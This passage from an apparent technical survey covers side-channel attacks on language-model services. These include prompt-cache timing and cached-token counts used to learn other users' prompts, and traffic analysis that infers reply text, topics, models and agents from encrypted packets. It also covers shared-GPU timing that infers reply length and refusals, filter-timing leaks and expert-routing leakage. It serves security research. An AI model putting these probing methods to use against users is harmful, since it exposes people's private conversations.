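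Differences in the output also suggested caching. In one series of 25 identical requests, six replies took 32 to 39 milliseconds and the rest took at least 76. The six fast replies all contained the same embedding, which differed very slightly from the usual one. In theory, reusing stored intermediate results should leave the output unchanged, but Gu and colleagues suspect that the service stored them at a lower numerical precision.

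### From detecting a cache to reading a prompt

An auditor can repeat the measurement 250 times with new random prompts, but someone who wants to know whether one particular prompt is cached has to rely on far fewer timings, often just one. Gu and colleagues used average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall, to measure how well a single timing separates possible hits from misses. Most services scored around 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The fastest replies were almost certainly hits, but many other hits were no faster than a typical miss.

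Repeating the measurement is difficult because the observer has to send a text to check whether it is cached, and a later hit may then be due to the observer's own request. Kocher's attacker could average out noise by collecting more timings, but here only the first timing is unaffected by earlier probes. A single probe also reveals at most a few bits of information, as Yan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Mirage*, which proposes a defence.

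Gu and colleagues tried to recover an unknown prompt token by token and failed. They could not reliably detect one additional matching token, and a single wrong token prevents all further matches.

Song and colleagues had more success in the laboratory. They identified cache hits and misses for individual tokens with 99% accuracy and recovered hidden instructions with an average accuracy of 89.0%, using about 111 queries per recovered token. Gu and colleagues were not convinced that the attack was a practical threat at the time, because it ran without network delay, relied on knowing what kind of prompt to expect, and could clear the cache between measurements.

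Song and colleagues also ran a test that was closer to ordinary use. They wrote an application that summarised documents with DeepSeek's commercial model and, as is common, sent all users' uploads through the developer's single account. One simulated user then tried to work out which of 200 known documents another had uploaded. When the other user had uploaded 100 of them, the accuracy was 89%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If that user had uploaded only two, the same false-alarm rate would produce about ten false flags and at most two correct ones.

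Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and returns them for any sufficiently similar question. A hit reveals roughly what somebody asked, even if the wording was different. In a test with an open-source semantic cache, Song and colleagues tried to detect requests that linked a particular name to a particular medical condition. One probe found 81.4% of them, but also falsely flagged 11.6% of the requests that had the right name and the wrong condition. Five probes found 95.4% and falsely flagged 15.2%.

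### What makes the signal stronger or weaker

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, measured how the timing difference depends on conditions that outsiders usually can't control. They ran open models on their own servers and compared the distributions of times to first token for hits and misses. As a measure of similarity they used the area that the two distribution curves have in common:

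overlap = ∫ min[f_hit(t), f_miss(t)] dt

Here f_hit and f_miss are the probability densities of the hit and miss times. The overlap is 1 when the two densities are identical and 0 when a single timing is enough to tell a hit from a miss.

Longer matches and larger models made cache hits easier to distinguish from misses. For a model with half a billion parameters, the difference was negligible because processing the whole prompt again took so little time. Models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters showed clear differences once the match was long enough, and the larger models needed shorter matches. The 7-billion-parameter model leaked less on an NVIDIA H100 chip than on the older, slower A100. These results follow from the formula for the time saved, since a longer match increases the number of tokens, a larger model increases the time per token, and a faster chip reduces that time.

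Load, by contrast, adds noise to the timings. As Pennas and colleagues sent more requests per second, waiting in queues and batches came to take up most of the total time. At high load, cache hits and misses were almost indistinguishable for every model and on both chips. An audit might therefore detect cache sharing at a quiet hour but miss it at a busy one.

Gu and colleagues also found that longer matches were easier to detect, but saw no clear relationship with model size when they compared Llama models on Fireworks. This is compatible with the findings of Pennas and colleagues, who held the load constant, which an outside auditor cannot do. On a commercial service, a popular small model may be busier than a large one, and the operator may spread a large model over more chips, which cancels some of the extra processing time. Model size is therefore probably a poor guide to how much a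 live service leaks.

### What providers say in 2026

The largest providers now state who can share a cache. Several narrowed sharing after Gu and colleagues reported their results. OpenAI had already ruled out sharing between organisations when it announced prompt caching in 2024, and its current guide repeats the rule. The table summarises that guide, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and Google Cloud's equivalent page.

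| Provider | Who can share a cache | What the customer's usage record contains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation, within one processing region | Tokens read from the cache and written to it |
| Anthropic | One workspace (a subdivision of an organisation); on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Google Cloud, one organisation | Tokens read from the cache and written to it |
| Google Cloud | One project | Tokens in the cached part of the prompt |

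Sharing can be narrower in practice than the policy allows. Anthropic says its programming tool, Claude Code, puts details such as the working directory near the start of each conversation, so sessions in different directories don't match, even within one workspace.

These rules separate the provider's direct customers from one another, but they don't automatically separate the users of an application that a customer has built. OpenAI warns developers about "cache-hit probing", in which one user submits guesses to learn what others have sent, and suggests a separate cache key for each user to help prevent it. Google Cloud similarly advises companies that serve many users to match cache boundaries to users' permissions.

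Relays make this problem larger. A relay such as OpenRouter gives its customers access to models from many companies through one account, and often forwards their requests under its own credentials. The provider then treats all of those customers as one organisation, so its rule against sharing caches between organisations does not prevent sharing among them.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested for cache sharing between customers in November and December 2025, using Gu and colleagues' threshold and 250 pairs of timings. Fahey found no sharing between separate accounts at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, although Fireworks had shared caches between customers in 2024. Separate OpenRouter accounts did share caches at all three providers, except when the OpenRouter customers supplied their own credentials for each provider.

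*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 28 model listings on OpenRouter and found cache sharing between accounts on 12 of them, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic. It also examined five open-source programs for running a relay. None gave each customer separate credentials by default, and all five allowed one customer to read another's cache when the two shared a credential. An operator can't always fix this by giving every customer a workspace, because Anthropic limits an organisation to 100.

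Even in these cases, a hit shows only that someone in the shared group sent the text, not which account sent it. Sun and colleagues used only their own accounts as "victims". On one live route, they recovered eight consecutive positions of a planted text, which Gu and colleagues could not do. The text carried only 16 bits, so it was one of 65,536 possibilities. They relied on the number of cached tokens in the usage record rather than timing.

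### Reported counts and inferred hits

A count of cached tokens shows that a prompt matched the cache, as a fast reply does, but more precisely. xAI's *Prompt Caching*, for example, describes a count of reused tokens and shows how it grows over a conversation. A customer can read the length of a match from one reply, whereas an auditor may need hundreds of timings just to show that matches occur.

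In Fahey's results, the usage records and the timing sometimes disagreed. For Groq through OpenRouter, the records reported a hit every time in the test between customers, but the timing difference fell well short of the threshold (p = 0.0017). When Fahey used a single account with Groq directly, confirmed hits were slower on average than misses, at 0.77 seconds against 0.46. For OpenAI through OpenRouter, 4.8% of the requests in the test between customers reported a hit. The timing test had no real chance of detecting this, since hits that rare produce a gap of only about 5 points. For Fireworks, timing revealed the sharing (p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵) but the records did not.

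A reported count therefore makes an existing leak much easier to observe, but doesn't create one. If only the customer's own prompts can match, the count is harmless and useful for checking a bill. It can also help researchers check their own experiments. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models by their one-token answers, recorded cache hits on 13.4% of requests. These hits didn't affect the results, because reusing a prompt's opening changes the speed and price of a reply but not the probabilities of the possible answers. Replaying a stored answer would have been a problem, so the study also looked for prompts to which a model always gave the same answer unusually fast. Of 2,040 cases with only one answer, 14 were that fast, and none was as fast as a stored answer would have been.

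The count of cached tokens is weak evidence because the provider produces it, and billed reasoning tokens have the same problem. A company that secretly shared its cache could report zero cached tokens, though timing might still expose it. But a provider can delay its cache hits until they look like misses, as Gu and colleagues note, and if it also reported zero cached tokens, it would pass both checks. Customers would lose the faster replies, but the provider would still save computing time.

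## Recordings of encrypted traffic

A network observer needs only to record the packets that pass between the victim and the service and compare them with recordings of known conversations. The observer doesn't have to send anything to the service or share a cache with the victim.

Packet sizes survive encryption because of how the usual ciphers work. They combine each byte of a message with a byte from a secret, random-looking stream, so 100 bytes of text become 100 bytes of encrypted text. TLS then adds a fixed amount, including a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering:

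size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

Some ciphers encrypt data in blocks of, for example, 16 bytes and round the size up to a whole block, which hides a little information about the data's size. No cipher can hide when a packet passes. *Whisper Leak* therefore attributes the leak to how services use encryption, not to a flaw in TLS.

When a service streams each token in its own packet, an observer who records a 300-token reply gets 300 packet sizes and 299 time gaps between packets. The sizes reveal the number of characters in each token, and the gaps reflect how fast the model generated the tokens.

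### From token lengths to sentences

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used the sizes to guess the text itself. Most of the assistants they examined, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, exposed the length of every or nearly every token. One of their examples is the sentence "I need more details about your rash." If each space counts as part of the word after it, the tokens have 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1 characters. The observer sees only this list, and replacing "more" with "some" would produce the same one. Even if the observer knew a whole sentence except for a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, there would be nearly 800,000 ways to fill the gaps.

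To choose among the candidates, the researchers trained a language model on a public collection of GPT-4 replies to translate lists of lengths into English. For each new sentence, the model also received its own guess at the previous one. The method worked because chatbots are repetitive, especially in their opening sentences, which often restate the question or use a stock phrase. When the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text instead, it got the topic of the opening right only about 5% of the time.

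The published paper reports that the method accurately reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%. An earlier version by Weiss and colleagues, whose main figures are about two percentage points higher, shows that these rates apply to the opening segment of a reply. For whole replies, the method inferred the topic 38% of the time, and only 0.3% of reconstructions were perfect. On traffic captured from live services, the topic rate for openings ranged from 18% to 53%, depending on the service and time of day.

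The test for a correct topic was also lenient. A reconstruction passed if it scored above 0.5 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. One sentence that passed was about how alcohol can harm sleep, but the real reply was about how it can harm the liver. An observer would have learned that the user was asking about alcohol and health, but would have been wrong about the health problem.

### Recognising one topic

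Exact token lengths are harder to obtain when a service groups its tokens or pads its packets. In *Whisper Leak*, published in November 2025, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft therefore tried only to detect whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, without recovering its words. Carlini and Nasr had already inferred topics from timing, but McDonald and Bar Or also used packet sizes and tested 28 models from many providers.

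The researchers used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version to each service 100 times. For comparison, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They varied the spacing slightly to make every request unique, so that the prompt cache would not interfere. For each service, they then trained three kinds of classifier on packet sizes and arrival times, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

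The main score was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for raising a flag is loosened, so the area is in effect the average precision that Gu and colleagues used for cache hits. A perfect classifier scores 100%. Guessing scores the share of true cases in the test, which would be about 46% for the mix of questions that McDonald and Bar Or collected.

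The best classifier exceeded 98% for 12 of the 28 models and 97% for 17. The paper's text gives 17 as the number above 98%, but its results table does not support this. The lowest figure was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models. The table below shows the best result for each kind of measurement for five of the models.

| Model | Estimated tokens per message | Sizes only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
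| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

Where scores were highest, sizes alone did nearly as well as sizes and timing together. Timing was more informative for services that sent several tokens at a time. For Claude 3 Haiku, sizes and timing were about equally informative, and combining them scored 11 points higher than either alone. For all three Gemini models, timing alone slightly outperformed sizes alone. But grouping tokens does not fully explain the differences between models, since the scores for two Alibaba models were still 99% even though they sent about 4.4 tokens per message.

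Wei and colleagues had much less success when they reworded their questions, but McDonald and Bar Or tested only new wordings and still got high scores. One reason may be that they had 80 versions to train on. Another is that the task was easier, because the classifiers only had to pick out one topic from a mix of unrelated questions. Nearly all the target questions ask whether something is illegal, and the replies probably have much in common. Few of the Quora questions would produce a similar reply. The experiment therefore can't show whether the classifiers would confuse money laundering with, say, tax evasion, which an observer would need to know before acting on a flag.

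Randomness in the replies gave little protection. In a separate test on GPT-4o, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made no statistically significant difference to the observer's scores. With about 121,000 recordings of the same model, the scores were still rising as the training set grew.

### When the topic is rare

The two kinds of conversation were almost equally common in these tests, but hardly anyone asks a chatbot about money laundering. Suppose there is one target conversation for every 10,000 others, and that a detector has a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a million other conversations it raises 1,000 false alarms. It also finds 50 of the 100 target conversations, so 50 of its 1,050 flags are correct and its precision is just under 5%. In general, at this ratio,

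precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-alarm rate)

To reach 50% precision, the detector could raise only 50 false alarms in the million, a false-alarm rate of 0.005% (one in 20,000).

McDonald and Bar Or projected their own results to the same ratio. The next table shows the projected precision for five models at three levels of recall.

| Model | AUPRC | 5% recall | 20% recall | 50% recall |
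|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout at Groq | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o at Microsoft | 90.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

An AUPRC above 90% can therefore coincide with a precision below 1%. But projected precision was 100% for eight of the 28 models at 50% recall, and for 17 at 20% recall. These figures look far better than the 5% in the worked example.

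A single false alarm probably explains the jump from 10.5% to 100% in the row for o1-mini. Under the formula, a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.043%, or one in about 2,340. The test set presumably contained about that many unrelated questions, a fifth of the total of 11,716. With no false alarms, the formula gives a precision of 100%, however rare the topic is assumed to be.

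So an entry of 100% means that the detector raised no false alarms on a sample of perhaps 2,340 other conversations, which is too small to show that the false-alarm rate is as low as one in 20,000. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.03% would have about an even chance of raising none in the same test, and its precision at 50% recall would be only 14%. Microsoft's announcement of *Whisper Leak* describes the results as evidence of a practical threat, but also calls the precision figures projections, limited by the amount and variety of the test data.

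Such a detector can do harm even with low precision. In the worked example, a flagged conversation is almost 500 times as likely as a random one to be about the target topic. An internet provider or a government could use the flags to decide whom to watch more closely, even though the detector would flag 20 people who had not raised the topic for each one who had.

Repeated observation could also raise precision. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1%, two conversations by the same person would both trigger false alarms only once in a million times. They may well not be independent, because someone who often asks about banking law could cause the same mistake every time. McDonald and Bar Or expected longer conversations and repeated observation to help an attacker, but tested neither.

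Several other conditions favoured the observer in this experiment. Each classifier covered one service and one topic, and the recordings came from cloud machines that sent single questions. On a home connection, the observer would first have to separate the replies from the household's other traffic. Several providers also changed their systems after McDonald and Bar Or warned them, so the scores apply to the services as they were before November 2025. *NetEcho*, from October 2025, reports that information leaked in most of the seven kinds of deployment it examined, despite the defences in place. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has used these methods against real people.

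### Recognising the model

The same recordings can also reveal which model produced the reply. In September 2026, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* reported a balanced accuracy of 97.7% at telling ten models apart, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers sent each of 60 prompts to each model 100 times, for a total of 60,000 recordings, and tested their classifier only on prompts that were not in its training data. All ten were small open models, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, that the researchers ran on their own server. They did not test commercial services.

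To find out which measurements mattered, they grouped 168 statistics into six families, then trained the classifier on each family alone and on the other five together. This comparison used only one recording of each prompt with each model, and the classifier was 95.7% accurate when trained on all the statistics.

| Family of statistics | Accuracy alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
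| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

A burst is an unbroken run of packets in one direction. Burst statistics include its data volume, its duration and the gap to the next burst, so they overlap with both sizes and timing. This explains why removing the sizes or the timing alone made no difference. The comparison somewhat favours bursts because they account for 75 of the 168 statistics, but they were still the only family whose removal noticeably reduced accuracy. A defence that disguised only sizes or only timing would probably leave the models recognisable.

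Much of this signal may have little to do with how the models process text. The size of the smallest burst in a reply hardly varied within a model, and took eight different values across the ten models. The researchers suggest that this size reflects fixed records added by the serving software, such as the message that marks the end of a reply. If so, the classifier relied partly on differences in serving software. They describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system, not of the model's architecture. Further training can also change the fingerprint, since the classifier could distinguish two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

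Timing was more useful for recognising what the user wanted. With the model held fixed, a classifier sorted prompts into six categories, including summaries, program code and mathematics. The user's own packets revealed a lot about the category, because some categories had much longer prompts. Using only the packets of the reply, the classifier was right 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. (The paper's abstract gives 76.7%, a figure that does not appear in the detailed results.) Timing alone reached 55.4%, the best result for any single type of feature, and packet sizes alone reached 49.1%. Code and mathematics were the hardest to tell apart, and their replies arrived at a similar pace. Each category had only ten prompts, so the test covers a small part of what people ask.

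The researchers also changed the conditions after training the classifier to recognise models. From a starting accuracy of 93.2%, the results were as follows:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions around the prompt | 69.5% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 75.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 88.8% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 80.0% |

These are large drops for changes that any user or developer might make for unrelated reasons. *Whisper Leak* found that temperature hardly matters, but its classifiers were probably trained and tested at the same temperature, in which case the results do not conflict. A classifier can handle varied replies but may lose accuracy when a setting differs from its training data.

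Adding more candidate models did less damage to accuracy, which fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 92.2% with twenty. With an older set of 35 statistics, it fell from 76.0% to 48.8%. The true model was always one of the candidates, and the classifier would have had to label any other model as one of them. The researchers also assumed that the observer could separate one interaction from the next.

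### Agents leave larger traces

An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Each tool adds its own pauses and transfers. For example, an agent that makes a picture may send a short description, send nothing while it generates the image, and then transfer a large file. These events are much coarser than the gap between two tokens and should be easier to detect despite network noise.

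In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, AgentPrint, to recognise 50 agents from encrypted traffic. It achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.866 out of 1. The median F1 stayed above 0.80 when the test included agents that were not in the training data. The researchers designed their prompts to bring out each agent's special functions. They note that an email-writing agent might simply answer a casual health question, and its traffic would then look like that of any other chat.

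The agents a person uses can reveal private information. Someone who regularly uses an agent for diagnosing diseases may be a doctor, or may be ill. Zhang, Deng and colleagues simulated people in 551 occupations that make heavy use of language models, and tried to infer which of 12 occupational groups each person belonged to from the agents they used. The right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, or 58.9% when the simulation covered all 923 occupations in their data, including those that use language models less. For 49 real participants the figure was 69.1%, but this test relied on their preferences among agents, not on months of watching their connections.

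The September 2026 benchmark extends the idea to teams of agents. Its classifier sorted the teams' work into ten kinds of task, such as bargaining, fixing bugs and analysing contracts, with a balanced accuracy of about 85%. When the observer could see only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5% for teams whose members all talked to one another and 78.0% for teams with a central planner. Training on one type of team and testing on the other reduced accuracy from 83% to 52%, so the classifier had evidently learned how the teams were organised as well as what they were doing.

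### Looking for unsanctioned agents

Companies have a legitimate reason to want this information, because employees increasingly run agents that their IT department has not approved. These agents can read files, execute commands and send company data to outside providers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) discusses whether a company could find them by analysing encrypted traffic, and cites AgentPrint and the September 2026 benchmark as evidence that this is possible in principle.

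Rarity is less of a problem in detecting unsanctioned agents on a company network than in surveillance for a forbidden topic. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey in which 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy. If one connection in 20 came from an unsanctioned agent, the detector in the worked example, with 50% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would be correct in about 96% of its alarms. A real company network might produce many more false alarms, and there seem to be no published field trials.

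Canale and Soulis nevertheless advise against relying on traffic analysis. The company would need a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. The result would be a probability that doesn't identify the program or person responsible. They also object on privacy grounds that a system able to infer topics comes uncomfortably close to reading content, which a policy enforcement tool should not do.

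The objection also applies to a classifier trained only to recognise agents, unless the company deletes the recordings quickly and limits who can use them. Such a classifier need not infer any topics, but it requires the same recordings, and the company could later train a second classifier on them that does. Even the agent's name can be revealing, as the experiment on occupations suggests.

An agent can also behave just like ordinary software. Canale and Soulis define a "behavioural twin" as a program that does everything the agent does but connects to a non-AI service. If the two behave identically, a detector that uses only behaviour must give them the same label, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin. In their tests, two simple rules based on running programs and open connections flagged every twin. Those rules did not use packet timing, and Canale and Soulis accept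 that the rhythm of a streamed reply might separate real agents from real automation. Nobody has yet made that comparison in their setting.

Their own detector avoids the problem by running on the employee's laptop, where it can usually look up which service a program is connected to. It doesn't read prompts or files, and it shows the employee a notice instead of blocking the agent. It flagged none of the twins and found all 12 test agents in most runs. But it scans only at intervals, and only about one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently. A recorder on the company network could record traffic continuously, but only while the laptop was using that network.

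## Measurements on shared hardware: reply length, refusals and expert routing

A co-tenant measures how fast its own program runs on a server it shares with the victim, and infers from any slowdown what the victim's program is doing. It sees none of the victim's network traffic, so padding packets or sending tokens in groups does not hinder it. Researchers have used this approach to estimate reply length and to guess whether a model refused a request. Others have tried to work out which experts a mixture-of-experts model used, and this could reveal the text itself.

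### How one program slows another

Cloud companies often rent the graphics chips in one server to different customers. Each chip has its own processing units and memory, but the chips also use the server's main memory, and several of them may reach it through the same memory controller. When one program keeps the controller busy, another program's requests take slightly longer. A customer who times reads from their own part of the main memory can therefore tell when another customer is active, and for how long, without access to that customer's data.

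In November 2026, Wei Song, Yuxin Cao and colleagues reported in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* how much this delay reveals about a language model. Their observer ran a program without special privileges and never sent a request to the victim's model.

In one test, a read took 872 nanoseconds when the victim's model was idle and about 6 nanoseconds longer when it was generating text. On the same machine, the idle read time could drift by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, so a single reading could not show whether the model was generating. By averaging many readings, the researchers could distinguish periods of generation from idle periods with an AUC of 0.888, and they detected nine of the ten requests set aside for testing.

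The delay depends on both how much data the victim moves and how many different parts of memory it uses. The researchers attribute the second effect to a separate component that translates the addresses in the chip's requests, using tables that are also in main memory. They think a program that spreads its data widely causes more table lookups, which compete with the co-tenant's reads. When they switched translation off, their AUC for detecting a test program fell to 0.57, close to guessing, and it rose to 1.00 when they switched translation back on. They did not observe the lookups directly, and switching translation off may have had other effects.

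The evidence about the memory controller is clearer. On another server, a victim using the same controller as the observer lengthened the observer's reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for a victim on a different controller. Putting customers on separate controllers is therefore an obvious defence.

### From delay to reply length

Zhang and colleagues showed that a network observer can often infer the output token count from how long a reply takes. A co-tenant can try the same thing by timing memory traffic instead of packets. This works only if the model keeps sending data to main memory, as it does when the operator stores part of the model there, either because the model doesn't fit on the graphics chip or to save money on chips.

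Song, Cao and colleagues calibrated their program on one run of a model and tested it on another. They scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 if the program ranks all the replies correctly by length and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one. When they fixed the length of each reply in advance, the correlation was between 0.95 and 0.998 for five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

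When the model could decide where to stop, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. Replies still had a limit of 256 tokens, and about two thirds of them reached it. Replies of equal length can't be ranked by length, so the test mostly measured how well the observer could recognise and rank the shorter ones. We can conclude little from it about how well the method would rank long answers.

All these correlations come from runs in which the program correctly separated each reply from the next. For the three larger models, it did so in six of nine runs. In the other three, it either missed more than half of the requests or detected more than twice as many as there were. Nine runs are too few to say how often the method works, since six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

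The separation also required the victim's requests to be at least a couple of seconds apart. With gaps of a second or less, the replies merged into one. When the victim's model handled two requests at a time, the program detected only two periods of activity in a test with 60 requests. This would be a serious obstacle on commercial services, which routinely process many requests together.

The researchers also compared duration with a coarse measure of how busy the hardware was. Duration was better for sorting the Llama model's replies into short, medium and long, but only equally good for most of the other models. This result did not meet the standard they had set before the test. They therefore claim that timing contains information about length, but not that it is the best way to obtain it.

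### Refusals

Song, Cao and colleagues inferred refusals from the same durations, labelling short replies as refusals. The results differed greatly across the four models they tested.

| Model | Did refusals take less time? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Yes | Balanced accuracy 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Yes | Balanced accuracy 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs; third run failed |
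| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Yes, by about 90 to 120 seconds | Two runs failed; third no better than guessing |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | No | No signal in any of three runs |

The best result corresponds to 42 correct guesses on 44 prompts, half of which the model refused. It comes from the smallest model, which is far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

The observer detects short replies and has to assume they are refusals. This assumption failed for Mistral, which refused only two of 22 forbidden prompts and refused no faster than it answered. Refusals would be just as hard to detect in a model that refused all 22 prompts but explained its reasons in several paragraphs. The observer could also mistake a short answer to a harmless question for a refusal.

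The results for Llama show that short refusals aren't enough. Its answers took a minute and a half or more longer than its refusals, the kind of difference that anyone with a clear view of the model could measure with a wristwatch. The observer still failed, in two of the three runs because the program could not separate the replies. (A gap this long is also a sign of how slowly these models ran with part of their data in main memory.)

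Refusals are also much rarer in ordinary use than in this test. Suppose a model refuses one request in 50 and the observer's errors are equally common for refusals and answers. With a balanced accuracy of 0.955, about 30% of the replies the observer labels as refusals would really be refusals. With 0.82, the better of the two results for the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 8% would be. These calculations still assume that every ordinary answer is long.

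An observer who correctly identified a refusal would learn that someone on the same server had sent a request the model treated as forbidden, but not what the request was about.

### A production setup that did not leak

Song, Cao and colleagues also tested a setup closer to a commercial service. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with an add-on called LMCache that moves stored results from the prompt cache to main memory. They looked for conditions that would produce a leak, trying four configurations, including one with 48 requests at once. The AUC for detecting whether the model was active stayed between 0.495 and 0.497, about what guessing would give, so an observer in these tests had no durations from which to infer reply length or refusals.

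The likely reason is that this setup writes to main memory in short bursts and writes almost nothing between them. A model on another serving program, SGLang, wrote continuously because its operator had placed part of its weights in main memory, and the observer could rank its reply lengths with a correlation of 0.996. However, the two tests ran on different servers, so something other than the bursts could explain the difference. In a further experiment with artificial traffic, continuous traffic was much easier to detect than bursts with the same peak rate, but it also moved about six times as much data. At equal average rates, the AUC was 0.57 for continuous traffic and 0.54 for bursts, so this experiment doesn't settle whether the bursts are the reason.

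The observer's inferences also failed unless the server's memory was already under load. An attacker could create the load, but this uses resources and the server's owner might notice. So the leak is most plausible where an operator runs a large model cheaply on a shared server and handles one request at a time. The researchers attacked only their own programs. They planned to inform hardware makers and cloud companies but did not report having done so.

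### The running time of safety filters

In these tests the models wrote their own refusals, but on a commercial service a refusal may come from a safety filter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was given a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a filter blocked 17.4% of them and the model wrote a refusal to another 6.2%. The filter therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of what a user would see as the model refusing.

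If one filter checks the prompt and another checks the finished reply, the total delay is, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026),

total delay = prompt filter + model + reply filter + 2 × network delay

The last term applies when the filters run as external services. The same paper cites running times of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different filters. The slowest takes longer than the 1.2 seconds that the invented service at the start of this report needed to write a 40-token refusal.

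The biggest timing difference is between filters that give only a verdict and filters that reason first. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, timed one of each on the same kind of graphics chip. The verdict-only filter processed the request and reply in a single pass and took 67.6 milliseconds. The reasoning filter wrote about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict and took 10.12 seconds, about 150 times as long. Na was studying speed and accuracy rather than leaks.

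A single-pass filter probably reveals little through its running time. The filter in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) writes one token, meaning "allow" or "block". It spends nearly all its time reading the input, which it has to do whatever the verdict. Its median time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, depending on load, and 90% of calls finished within about 60 milliseconds. A reasoning filter could reveal more if it wrote longer explanations for one verdict than for the other. Na found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and whether the verdict was correct, but that doesn't show whether the reasoning differs in length between harmful and harmless cases.

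The verdict may have a larger effect on what happens afterwards. If a filter blocks the prompt before the model starts, the service saves all the time it would have spent on the reply. If a filter checks the finished reply before the user sees any of it, passing and blocking take equally long. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that such a filter is awkward for a service that streams, because the service must either hold back the reply or show text that the filter has not yet approved. Newer filters therefore check the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway, which leaves a short reply.

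Even an observer who recognised every interrupted reply would have only weak evidence that any given one was harmful. Na's single-pass filter, set to check each sentence and intervene early, stopped 95.0% of harmful answers, typically after 7% of the text, but also stopped 28.5% of harmless ones. If one answer in 50 were harmful, only about 6% of the interrupted answers would be harmful. A stricter threshold for interrupting would stop fewer harmless answers but miss more harmful ones.

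No public study appears to have inferred a filter's verdict on a language model's prompt or reply from timing alone. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) comes closest, but it combined timing with the wording of the reply and technical details of the web response, according to a summary by the security company Mindgard. *Exposing the Guardrails* used response times to infer which filters OpenAI's image generator DALL·E contained, but DALL·E is not a language model, and the question concerned its design, which customers can investigate with their own prompts. Researchers have not tested whether someone watching a stranger's traffic could tell a filter's block from a model's short refusal.

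### How much text the choice of experts contains

Timing a reply gives an observer one number. Knowing which experts a mixture-of-experts model used could reveal far more, because the model selects experts again for every token, in every layer that contains them. The risk depends on how much of the text an observer could recover from a perfect record of these selections, and on how good a record an outsider could obtain.

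Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, studied the first question with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and uses four experts per layer for each token. The number of possible choices in one layer is

32! / (4! × 28!) = 35,960

which corresponds to about 15.1 bits of information. Over 24 layers this gives an upper limit of 363 bits per token. The real amount is much lower, because the model uses some combinations far more often than others and its choices in different layers are related. After measuring how often each combination occurred, Nuriyev and Kulp lowered the limit to 206 bits. For comparison, it takes at most 17.6 bits to specify one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088. There is therefore plenty of room for the choices to identify the token, but the calculation doesn't prove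 that they do. They also depend on the surrounding text, and much of the information may be repeated from layer to layer.

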